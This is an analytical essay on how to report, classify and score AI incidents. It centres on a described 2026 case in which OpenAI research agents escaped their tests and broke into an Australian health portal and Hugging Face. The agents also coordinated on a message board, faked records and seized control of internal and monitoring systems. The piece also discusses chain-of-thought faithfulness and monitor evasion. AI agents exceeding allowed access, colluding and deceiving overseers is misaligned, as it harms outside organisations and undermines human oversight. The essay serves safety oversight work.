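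The notice then went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read it the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They escalated the incident but rated its impact as "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it only on 19 September, nine days after the email. Five days later, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised to find out why government systems had missed the breach. It may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

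The "low" rating was defensible as a measure of damage, since the agent had deleted nothing and had left itself no way back in. But the event was important because an AI agent had broken into a government computer without anyone telling it to, and an impact rating doesn't record that. Because the form has no other measure of importance, a report can be rated accurately and still go to the wrong people.

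### Why fixed categories fail

People build categories from events they have already seen. When a new kind of event occurs, the person filling in the form picks the closest category, and the details that made the event new can be lost from the record.

OpenAI's response before the breach illustrates this. On 27 June, responders dealt with suspicious network activity. On 5 July, they dealt with a failed service and then a compromised one, which they shut down. They also removed the agents' access, fixed the flaw they had found and told the software's maker. These were sensible responses to a security vulnerability, but separate agents had started to cooperate, which was unusual, and fixing one flaw did little about that. Responders had known about the agents' message board since 27 June, but OpenAI writes that neither its existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent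 to the leaders in charge of incident response in early July.

A free-text field lets a reporter record a fact that fits no category. It should come before the list of categories, because someone who has just ticked "service outage" is likely to describe an outage. The field could prompt the reporter to describe what surprised them and what they still can't explain. Form designers prefer tick boxes because free-text answers are slow to read and hard to count.

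An "other" category is useful only if somebody reads the reports in it. If an office receives 2,000 reports a year and 5% are "other", one person can read those 100 at about two a week. If the categories are so outdated that 60% are "other", the office has 1,200 to read and should redesign the scheme. A language model could sort them into groups first, but METR's experience suggests checking its work. The AI agents that METR used as analysts left a large amount of data out of one draft figure, reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying.

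Once the office has recognised a new kind of event, it can reclassify old reports. This is roughly how OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in. After July, the company knew what to look for and searched the records of billions of earlier training and test runs, which had contained the agent's actions since June. Reclassification is possible only if the old records were kept, preferably with their original descriptions, since an old label may have nothing in common with the new one.

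Reclassification also distorts trends. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state's lawsuit alleges OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI may have found some of those incidents only because it searched for them. An analyst who dated each one by its discovery would see a sudden rise in failures in August. The database should therefore store the dates of the event, its discovery and each change of category.

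### Alerts on a single case

Waiting for a pattern is a bad plan when the first case could be catastrophic. Drug regulators have the same problem, because a medicine's most dangerous side effects may be too rare to show up in statistics for years.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) collects reports of suspected side effects and looks for reactions that occur unusually often with one medicine. A standard measure is the reporting odds ratio:

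ROR = (a/b) / (c/d)

Here a is the number of reports of the reaction for this medicine, and b is the number of its other reports. For all other medicines, c and d are the corresponding numbers. Suppose a new medicine has 400 reports, one of which is of aplastic anaemia, a condition in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. Among a million reports for other medicines, 1,000 are of aplastic anaemia. Then

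ROR = (1/399) / (1,000/999,000) ≈ 2.5

The 95% interval around this estimate comes from multiplying and dividing it by e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)). With a single case, the square root is at least 1, so the interval is wide, in this example from about 0.35 to 18. The medicine might be harmless, or it might multiply the odds by 18. Before treating the statistics as a signal, regulators usually require several reports and an interval that lies entirely above 1, and one report of aplastic anaemia would fail both tests.

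The EMA therefore keeps a list of *designated medical events*, which are serious conditions that medicines often cause, such as aplastic anaemia, acute liver failure and some severe skin reactions. Reviewers examine every report of these conditions, regardless of the statistics. A single case is informative when the condition rarely has other causes, so the list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population. One heart attack in an elderly patient, for example, is weak evidence that a medicine caused it.

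A developer could keep an equivalent list for its AI agents. The list could include copying weights, entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, taking administrator control of the developer's own systems, and disabling monitoring. The first two would also suit a legal duty to report. A single report of anything on the list would go the same day to a named senior person, who would have the power to stop the run.

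Being able to stop a run matters as much as detecting a problem with it. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected a later escape, on 20 September, within minutes. Nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

The EMA's list can reveal that a new medicine causes a familiar disease, and an AI list could likewise reveal a new way of breaking into a computer. Detecting an unknown kind of harm would still depend on someone reading the free text attentively.

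The list might have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The discovery of 5 July would have triggered it, six days before the break-in, and a senior person might have kept the tests closed. But it is easy to write a rule that catches an event after reading a detailed account of it.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. His complaint calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), while OpenAI calls it unexpected. Both have an obvious interest in how they describe it. People without a case to defend were also surprised, at least at the time. Hugging Face's chief executive said in early August that it felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, which also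 quotes Bonta. One of METR's investigators, writing personally on Planned Obsolescence, was surprised too.

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome changes people's view of its likelihood. Participants read a short passage about a war in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated from the passage alone how probable each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the outcome and told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had occurred.

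| Outcome | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate from the group given this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff had people read a passage and told them one of several endings, at most one of which was true. Being told an ending made it seem between 15 and 23 percentage points more likely. It also changed which facts in the passage people thought mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew an ending to answer as they would have without it. They still gave inflated estimates, so telling an investigator to ignore the outcome probably won't be enough.

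Hindsight bias makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose a company has 200 similar alerts a year, and one of them comes before a serious breach. An investigator who works backwards from the breach finds a warning, but when staff saw the alert, it had only a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on, and OpenAI itself writes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". To judge the staff who saw a signal, an investigator would need to know how many similar signals had led to nothing.

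Some signals were stronger than others, however. A single failed attempt by an agent on 8 May would have been hard to interpret, but by 5 July responders had found that agents had administrator-level control of an internal service. Even without much hindsight, that finding seems to have deserved more than a two-day pause.

*Outcome bias* affects how people judge a decision, rather than how they judge a probability. In one case from *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988), a doctor decides to perform a bypass on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve the man's pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. In some versions the operation succeeds, and in others the patient dies. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient lived, although they had the same information about the risk in both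 cases. Most of those asked agreed that the outcome shouldn't count.

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided not to stop a test. The decision looks negligent after the breach, but if the agents had never got out, it might have looked like a reasonable refusal to interrupt important work over a noisy alert. Outcome bias can also make reckless decisions look acceptable. This is a particular problem for rare failures, because a decision that risks one usually turns out fine, and then nobody investigates it.

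### Keeping an investigation fair

An investigator can reduce both biases by preserving evidence early, before anyone knows which parts will matter. A system could copy its logs to separate storage whenever a serious alert sounds. OpenAI copied the contents of the main message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained control of systems that could have let them change those contents. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, but can't rule it out. A copy made a week earlier would have removed this doubt.

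Investigators should also write down rival causes. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Hal Arkes and colleagues asked neuropsychologists who knew a patient's diagnosis to estimate how likely they would have thought that diagnosis before learning it. Those who first had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less bias. For the Hugging Face breach, investigators might have to argue separately for the impossible tasks, the training and the absence of ordinary safeguards as the main cause, and list the evidence that would count against each.

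The third safeguard is a *record of what was knowable, when and by whom*. The record should cover "by whom" because a company can have information that its decision-makers lack, as OpenAI did with the message board. OpenAI's (2026) public notice of 21 July has dated updates above the original text, so readers can follow how the company's account changed. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting as long as they are made openly.

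With such a record, a company could test its own judgement. It could take the file as it stood on 27 June, mix it with files on alerts that led to nothing, and ask experienced staff from elsewhere which tests they would have stopped. If they picked out the right file, the warning was probably clear. This works only if the reviewers do not recognise the case, which would be hard to ensure with one this famous.

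### Learning from one event

A single breach is a very small sample. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz discuss how organisations learn from events that have happened once or not at all. They suggest that an organisation can learn more from an event by examining more aspects of it and by having people with different interests interpret it. It can also study *near-histories*, events that almost happened, and *hypothetical histories*, which are imagined.

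The Hugging Face breach contains many smaller events to examine. Hundreds of agents came across the message board, and their transcripts record how they responded. An analyst can check whether an agent was more likely to join in after a direct request, or late in a long task. But the cases are not independent, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model and read the same messages. A different model might have behaved quite differently.

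Agents planted altered software inside OpenAI's own research systems, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other program had run it. This is a near-history, an event that almost happened. An investigator could work out what would have followed if another program had run the software, though how to score such a case is a separate problem. March, Sproull and Tamuz warn that near-histories are ambiguous, because a narrow escape is evidence both of danger and of the organisation's ability to avoid disaster.

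"Learning from Samples of One or Fewer" distinguishes between reliable and valid learning in organisations. Learning is *reliable* if people come to share a stable interpretation of what happened, and *valid* if that interpretation helps them predict and control what happens next. An organisation can have either one without the other. For example, everyone at a company may agree that a breach was a freak combination of circumstances, and that stable agreement may be wrong. This is a good reason to keep OpenAI and METR's disagreement about the agents' motive on the record instead of merging their explanations into one official account.

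### Causes of agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, sorts the causes of such events into *system factors* in the agent itself, *contextual factors* in its surroundings, and *cognitive factors*, which are errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The last term is borrowed from research on human error and doesn't require the agent to have a mind like a person's.

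| Factors | Possible causes of the Hugging Face breach | Data needed to check them |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training had rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their surroundings | Training records, earlier versions of the model, and access to the model itself |
| Contextual | Impossible tasks, messages from other agents, and missing safeguards | Instructions, permissions, settings and the full message board |
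| Cognitive | Agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task | Complete transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and repeated runs |

Several of these explanations can be true together, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The figure of 47 from OpenAI's data suggests that the impossible tasks were a strong cause, but agents also work longer on tasks they can't solve, and the extra time might explain part of the effect. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the message board. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could give agents impossible tasks with a short time limit and solvable tasks with a long one.

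In a later experiment, OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and software that surround its commercial products could reduce their tendency to attack the test's infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence for a remedy but weaker evidence about the cause, because strong instructions might suppress behaviour that began in training.

Experiments of this sort need the model that misbehaved. OpenAI shut down the research model on 25 July, encrypted it and restricted access. This was reasonable after what the model had done, but it meant that METR could not rerun it. A developer could contain a model and still allow such experiments by keeping a sealed copy that investigators can run in a far more secure setting. Without a copy, investigators can learn what the agents did but only guess what they would have done under slightly different conditions. The Decoder's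 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what the agents would have done among the questions that METR wants future investigations to answer, along with whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Is written reasoning good evidence?

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators a record from the time of the decision. Investigators of human accidents have nothing comparable. A pilot, for example, recalls a decision only afterwards, and hindsight bias may distort the memory.

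In the Hugging Face case, agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and faking their records. They made little effort to disguise this, even though a scorer with full access to their transcripts could have read it. METR suspects this is partly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning. If a developer penalised such reasoning during training, a model might learn to stop writing it down while still acting on it.

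In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. An investigator who relied on the reasoning would usually have missed the real cause of the answer. Both models are old now, and newer ones may be better or worse.

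The hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model's written reasoning is more dependable when the task is too difficult to do without it. Breaking into a company over several days is such a task. The agents had to write down plans, share them and refer back to them, so investigators could compare the plans with their messages and actions.

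An agent's reasoning is fairly good evidence of what it planned and what information it had. If an agent writes that an action is outside its task and then takes the action, it probably didn't misunderstand the task. The reasoning is poorer evidence of why the agent was inclined to behave that way. A transcript can't show whether a training run in May made an agent more willing to join an attack in July, because the agent has no record of its own training. OpenAI and METR had access to much of the same reasoning and still described the motive differently.

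Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so METR had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the agent analysing the transcript failed to make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no specific evidence that the analysing agents were lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. Having a model from a different developer also read the transcripts, and people check a random sample of both readings, would make a shared blind spot less likely.

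## Scoring an event by what it could have become

Services Australia rated the Medicare break-in "low" because its staff were rating the damage, and the agent had caused very little. When an alarming event does little damage, European aviation authorities and the US nuclear regulator score it by how bad the outcome could have been and how close that outcome came to happening.

### The European aviation scheme

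Aviation authorities have traditionally sorted the worst events into accidents and serious incidents. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) thinks this gives a poor picture of risk. In EASA's example, quoted in *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018), a ground vehicle hitting and badly damaging an aircraft counts as an accident, while two aircraft very nearly colliding in flight counts as a serious incident, even though the near-collision is far more dangerous.

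The EU's newer European Risk Classification Scheme sets this distinction aside. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), scorers rate an occurrence, aviation's word for a reported safety event, by its "worst likely accident outcome" and how close it came to that outcome, regardless of what actually happened. Since January 2023, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) has required national authorities to review the score on each occurrence report and correct it where necessary.

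The scorer first chooses the type of accident the occurrence was most likely to become. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* lists ten types, which it calls *key risk areas*. Four cover collisions with another aircraft in the air, something on the runway, an obstacle such as a power line, and the ground. The other six are loss of control in flight, leaving the runway, fire or loss of cabin pressure, damage on the ground, other injuries, and security breaches, including cyberattacks.

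The scorer then estimates how many people could have died, mostly from the size of the aircraft, and this determines a letter.

| Letter | Worst likely outcome | Value if no barriers remain |
|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 deaths | 1,000,000 |
| S | 20 to 100 deaths | 500,000 |
| M | 2 to 19 deaths | 100,000 |
| I | One death | 10,000 |
| E | Injuries but no deaths | 1,000 |

An occurrence that could not have led to an accident gets the letter A and a value of zero.

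The second half of the score is a number from 0 to 9 for the barriers between the event and the accident it could have become. The scheme has eight barriers in a fixed order, each with a weight. The scorer identifies the barrier that stopped the event and decides which of the later ones would still have worked. Earlier barriers don't count because the event had already got past them. The scorer adds the weight of the barrier that stopped the event to the weights of the later ones that would have worked, divides the total by two and rounds up.

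Suppose a controller mistakenly clears an airliner to descend through another's altitude, and each can carry more than 100 passengers. Nobody notices until the onboard collision warning systems tell the pilots to separate, and the pilots do so. The worst likely outcome is a mid-air collision, so the event gets the letter X. The table shows one plausible way to judge the barriers, first in clear weather and then in cloud.

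| Barrier | Weight | Clear weather | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft and equipment | 5 | Not counted | Not counted |
| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 | Not counted | Not counted |
| 3. Regulations and procedures | 3 | Not counted | Not counted |
| 4. Human awareness and action | 2 | Failed | Failed |
| 5. Warning systems | 3 | Stopped the event | Stopped the event |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | Remained | Failed |
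| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 | Remained | Remained |
| 8. Low-energy event | 1 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Total | | 5 | 4 |

In clear weather, the pilots might still have seen each other and swerved if the warnings had failed. The total of 5 gives a barrier score of 3, so the occurrence scores X3. In cloud, they would not have seen each other, so the same occurrence would score X2.

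Each step in the barrier score divides the value by ten, so X3 is worth 1,000 and X2 is worth 10,000. The scheme's optional urgency colour also changes, from yellow (elevated risk) at X3 to red (high risk) at X2. This difference comes from one point for a swerve that never happened, and another scorer could reasonably dispute that point or the one for luck.

Under these rules, EASA's own example works as intended, with the near miss ranked above the ground collision. If two airliners miss each other purely by luck, the total is 1 and the score is X1, worth 100,000. The ground collision happened, so no barriers remained, and if nobody could have died it scores E0, worth 1,000. The definition of E mentions only minor aircraft damage, so a scorer might choose I for substantial damage and get 10,000, which is still lower than the near miss.

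Adding the weights amounts to multiplying probabilities. Every two points of weight divide the value by ten, so giving a working warning system three points implies that it cuts the chance of a collision by a factor of about 30. The regulation sets these weights without citing failure rates. It also gives a barrier the same weight whether the scorer knows or merely assumes that it remained, so a scorer who knows little about an event can easily make it look safe.

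Authorities can add the values to compare categories of risk. One X1 counts as much as 10,000 occurrences worth 10 each, so a few near-disasters can dominate a total. Werfelman reports that when EASA applied the scheme to airline and business aircraft occurrences from 2013 to 2017, runway excursions and loss of control had the highest total scores. But EASA rated 103 of the airlines' 114 accidents and serious incidents in 2017 as higher risk. That rating covers 90% of the events, so it does little to rank them, although the underlying scores are more detailed.

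The scheme may be more useful for finding dangerous events among reports that look minor. In the EASA slides *European Risk Classification Sheme*, Pelchen-Medwed (2023) suggests that accident investigators check the red and upper yellow scores for serious incidents they might otherwise miss. Because investigators and the national aviation authority may score the same occurrence separately, Pelchen-Medwed adds that each country should agree in advance whose score prevails.

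### Precursors at US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates a probability instead of adding up points. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to a committee that reviewed an early NRC study of reactor risk and, in 1978, recommended using the study's methods to analyse precursors. The following year, the Three Mile Island accident damaged a reactor core, and an inquiry concluded that the regulator and the industry had to evaluate operating experience systematically. The NRC set up the programme in response.

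The work begins with the event reports that plants must send to the NRC. A contractor screens them for signs such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. One open-ended criterion covers any event that, in the reviewer's experience, could have led to core damage, so an unfamiliar kind of event can be selected for further review if the reviewer recognises the danger. The screening removes about 85% of reports.

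Analysts then use a computer model of the plant. Its event trees branch at each point where a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail, and its fault trees show which combinations of broken parts would disable each system. The analysts mark whatever failed in the real event as failed and leave everything else to fail at its usual rate. They add up the probabilities of all the branches that end in core damage to get the *conditional core damage probability*.

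When equipment is broken for weeks but nothing happens that requires it, the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted, counting at most a year. Analysts also look for other equipment that was out of action at the same time. In one of the NRC's examples, a backup generator fails its monthly test and turns out to have been unusable since the previous one. For five days of that month, the plant's other generator was down for maintenance. If the plant had lost outside power during those five days, it would have had no backup generator.

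The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the thresholds:

- A *precursor* has a score of at least 1 in a million.
- An *important precursor* has a score of at least 1 in 10,000.
- A *significant precursor* has a score of at least 1 in 1,000, and the NRC includes it in reports to Congress.

The lowest threshold can be higher at some plants for events that begin with a disturbance such as a reactor shutdown. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in 2024 scored 6 in a million but didn't count, because that plant's threshold was 18 in a million.

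US nuclear plants issued 165 event reports in 2024, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Screening removed 141, and analysis of the other 24 found nine precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a generator failure for which the plant had issued no report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. According to the NRC, no event at a commercial plant in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for its report to Congress on abnormal occurrences.

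From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them (2.7%) accounted for about 65% of the total risk. That is even more concentrated than losses under a Pareto law with an exponent of 1.2, where the worst 2.7% make up about 55% of the total. The number of precursors alone was therefore a poor guide to the risk.

The NRC has also scored events from before the programme existed. One of the highest scores, a conditional core damage probability of 0.4, is for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant that disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. An engineer started the fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The most recent significant precursor, at Davis-Besse in 2002, scored 0.006.

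### The storm at Duane Arnold

One of the decade's two important precursors occurred on 10 August 2020, when a storm with winds that may have reached 130 miles per hour damaged all six outside power sources at Duane Arnold, a nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators supplied its safety systems. Debris then clogged a strainer in the cooling water for one generator. Operators bypassed it, and the generator kept running. They restored outside power to the safety systems after about 25 hours.

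The core suffered no damage, and NRC inspectors found no violation of more than minor significance. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) still gave the storm a score of 8 in 10,000. In the most likely route to core damage, which accounts for about 35% of the score, both generators fail, two backup systems for putting water into the reactor also fail, and the operators can't restore power within 30 minutes. A regulator that examined only mistakes and violations would have seen little reason to study the event.

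The score depends heavily on judgement. The plant had portable pumps and generators for emergencies. Without them, the score would have been about ten times higher. Suitable reliability data for this equipment didn't yet exist. Preliminary industry figures suggested that portable generators fail to start three to ten times as often as fixed ones, and the analysts used a factor of three. They also assumed a 1 in 10 chance that operators would fail to connect a firewater pump, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that they would fail to bypass a clogged strainer.

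The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* gave an earlier figure of 1 in 1,000, exactly the threshold for a significant precursor. The final figure was just below it. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs, so which side of the threshold the storm fell on means little. The NRC described the analysis to other plants in an information notice, *IN 2021-03* (2021), even though the final figure was below the threshold.

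### The formula behind both

Both systems are versions of one calculation:

score = sum over outcomes of (probability of escalation to that outcome, given the event × loss from that outcome)

Harm that has already happened has a probability of 1. The NRC considers one outcome, core damage, and treats it as equally bad at every plant, so it ranks events by probability alone. The aviation scheme also considers one outcome per occurrence, but the size of the loss varies, and the scheme uses barriers in place of a probability.

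The formula can rank two invented AI events. In the first, a chatbot error that can't escalate costs a company's customers $500,000. In the second, an agent breaks out of its test environment and staff contain it before it does any damage, but the breakout could have caused a $1 billion loss.

| Event | Loss so far | Possible further loss | Chance of further loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot error | $500,000 | None | None | $500,000 |
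| Breakout, higher estimate | None | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million |
| Breakout, lower estimate | None | $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |

The breakout deserves the investigator if its chance of becoming a severe failure was above 1 in 2,000. Below that, the chatbot incident does. Two competent analysts could easily differ by a factor of ten, with one estimating 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 10,000, and they would then disagree about which incident to investigate first.

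Scoring only the worst outcome can also rank events in the wrong order. Suppose the breakout also had a 1 in 40 chance of a $20 million loss, for example from stolen customer data. That adds $500,000 to its score, so even at the lower estimate the breakout now scores $600,000 and ranks first. The aviation scheme would leave out the $20 million loss if the scorer had chosen the $1 billion loss.

An AI score would also need an open-ended scale. The letter X covers both 101 deaths and 500 deaths, which matters little in aviation because the number of seats limits the loss. Nothing comparable limits the loss from an AI system. A top category of "over $1 billion" would treat a loss of just over $1 billion the same as a $1 trillion loss, and with heavy-tailed losses, most of the expected harm may come from events above $1 billion.

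The formula gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion the same score as a certain loss of $1 million. An office may reasonably consider the first worse, since a society can recover from a thousand small losses more easily than from one enormous one. The office would do better to apply that preference as a separate multiplier than to raise the probability, because readers could not tell from a raised probability whether it thought a disaster was likely or just very bad.

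### What AI lacks

The $1 billion loss is a guess, and the 1 in 1,000 chance is even harder to justify. NRC analysts can calculate that kind of probability because a reactor has one well-defined bad outcome and engineers have mapped the main routes to it. An escaped agent, however, could steal money, sabotage a supplier, sell data or do something nobody has thought of. An analyst who leaves a route out of the model in effect gives it a probability of zero.

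A nuclear analyst also knows how often the equipment fails. Plants test their backup generators regularly and report failures, so the NRC can combine experience from many sites. For an AI safeguard such as a permission check, a developer would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, according to the rule of three. Even then, trials with ordinary requests would provide little evidence of how well the check works against an agent that, unlike a storm that cuts power to a plant, searches for a way around the safeguard.

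Scoring is also harder when barriers share a weakness. At Duane Arnold the same debris threatened the strainers of both generators, so the analysts assumed that about one failure event in eight would block both. Suppose two safeguards remained after the breakout and each fails once in 100 attempts. Both would fail once in 10,000 attempts if their failures are independent, but about once in 1,000 if a tenth of each one's failures also disable the other. These are the two estimates in the table, so the ranking can depend on whether the safeguards are independent.

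Reactors change slowly, so the NRC's analysts were able to start from a model of Duane Arnold that was over a year old and adjust it for the storm. A developer may replace an AI agent's underlying model, tools and permissions several times in that period, and the old failure rates may then no longer apply.

### Partial substitutes

An AI office could still borrow parts of these systems. The simplest part is a set of severity bands, each covering a tenfold range of possible losses. People who can't agree whether a loss would be $300 million or $800 million may well agree that it would be between $100 million and $1 billion.

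Some AI classifications already include potential harm in this rough way. The OECD's "serious hazard" category does, but it doesn't measure how close the harm came to happening. A research paper about a flaw in a pump-control agent and an agent one click away from stopping the pumps could both be classified as serious hazards. The MIT tracker's severity scores come from published accounts of harm, so they reflect actual harm better than near misses.

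Counting the remaining barriers would supply some of the missing information. When the agent tried to take control of its own monitoring servers, a permission check refused the request. An investigator might find that an alert also reached staff, which would show that a second barrier was working. The company may believe that its network rules would have blocked the agent too, though nobody has tested them. The report could then list one barrier that stopped the event, one more that was known to work, and one that was only assumed to work. This would separate known barriers from assumed ones, which the aviation scheme treats alike.

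Counting barriers makes three weak ones look better than one strong one. EASA corrects for this by weighting its barriers, but nobody could yet defend a similar set of weights for AI. For now, the count is most useful for comparing events within one company, where the same barriers recur. A permission check that is repeatedly the only barrier left deserves attention even if nobody knows its failure rate.

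The NRC's search for overlapping faults would also work well for AI incidents. One team may report that monitoring was down for two days, and another that an agent had excessive permissions for a week. Each fault is minor by itself, but if the dates overlap, the agent was working unmonitored with those permissions, which is more serious. Finding such pairs requires accurate start and end dates, and someone who can read both teams' reports.

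If an office does estimate a probability, it can give a range instead of a single number. The breakout would then score between $100,000 and $1 million. The chatbot's $500,000 lies inside that range, so nobody knows which event ranks first. The office might spend a day studying the breakout's logs before assigning its investigator, because new evidence could change the breakout's score but probably not the chatbot's.

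#### Replaying the event

A developer can also do something that a nuclear plant can't, which is to repeat the event with one safeguard removed. It would rebuild the agent's surroundings on isolated computers, disable the barrier that stopped it and run the same task many times. The probability of escalation is then roughly

P(escalation) = P(safeguard fails) × P(escalation, given that it fails)

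Suppose the agent reaches the simulated equivalent of a $1 billion loss in 30 of 1,000 replays, and other tests suggest that the safeguard fails once in 50 attempts. The probability of that loss is 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, so the breakout scores $600,000. Random variation in the replays gives a 95% range of about $420,000 to $850,000. This is much narrower than the earlier range, but it still includes the chatbot's $500,000 and doesn't account for uncertainty in the safeguard's failure rate.

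In a replay, the agent might recognise the simulation and behave differently, or the simulated company might be easier to attack than a real one. The developer also needs a preserved copy of the model, which investigators of the Hugging Face breach could not run. If the isolation fails, the replay could cause another incident. Even if the agent never causes the loss in 1,000 replays, by the rule of three the chance could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which here gives a score of up to $60,000.

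### Imagined catastrophes

A critic of potential-harm scoring can object that anyone who wants a high score can invent one by claiming a large enough loss with a probability too small to test. Suppose somebody claims that the chatbot error had a one in a million chance of starting a panic that would cost $10 trillion. The claim adds $10 million to the score, 20 times the real loss, and no practical experiment could show that the true chance was one in a billion.

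This is a serious problem for the bare formula, but less so for the aviation scheme, whose scorers look for the worst *likely* outcome and estimate possible deaths mainly from the size of the aircraft. The panic would not count under that rule. But the rule has loopholes. An aircraft of any type in a heavily populated area goes in the category of more than 100 deaths, so a two-seater over a city can get the same letter as a full airliner. Another clause admits any situation in which more than 100 deaths "may be possible".

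A strict rule about likelihood would also exclude part of the tail that the score is supposed to capture. Few people would call a 1 in 10,000 outcome likely, yet such an outcome accounts for the breakout's entire $100,000 at the lower estimate. For AI, a better rule might be to count an outcome only if each step towards it has already happened somewhere or worked in a test. Reporters could then score an agent that escapes and then steals data, but they would still need the free-text field to describe worries about an unknown kind of disaster.

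Written scenarios make exaggeration easier to detect. The Duane Arnold analysis lists every failure on the way to core damage and gives each a probability, so a sceptic can dispute the estimate for the firewater pump without having to argue about nuclear power in general. The scenario for the breakout could be just as specific, listing the systems the agent could reach, the credentials it held and the barriers it still had to pass. Someone who wanted to raise the score would have to change a particular step and defend the change.

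It also helps to write down the argument for a model's safety before anything goes wrong. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers prepare a *national security case* before releasing a frontier model, a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would be an incident, even if it harmed nobody, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

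Under this proposal, a reporter needn't imagine a catastrophe, because the developer has already written down the claims that must be true for the model to be safe. The reporter only has to show that an event makes one of those claims less credible. But the result is a yes or a no, so the agency would still need a way to rank incidents. The developer also writes the claims, and vague ones are hard to discredit. A new kind of event might contradict nothing in the document because nobody thought to include the relevant claim. Ortega's proposal covers publicly released models, which would exclude most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use.

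Independent scorers are the other protection. At the NRC, a second analyst and a manager check every evaluation of a potential precursor, and the plant's owner gets 30 days to comment on each evaluation that exceeds the threshold. The owner has an interest in a lower score but knows the plant best. An AI office could have two people score an event separately before they discuss it, and then let the developer correct factual errors.

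The office should then measure how well its scorers agree. Simple percentages are misleading when severe events are rare. Suppose two people each sort the same 100 incidents and each mark ten as severe, but only five appear on both lists. They agree about 90 of the 100 incidents, which sounds impressive. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

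kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

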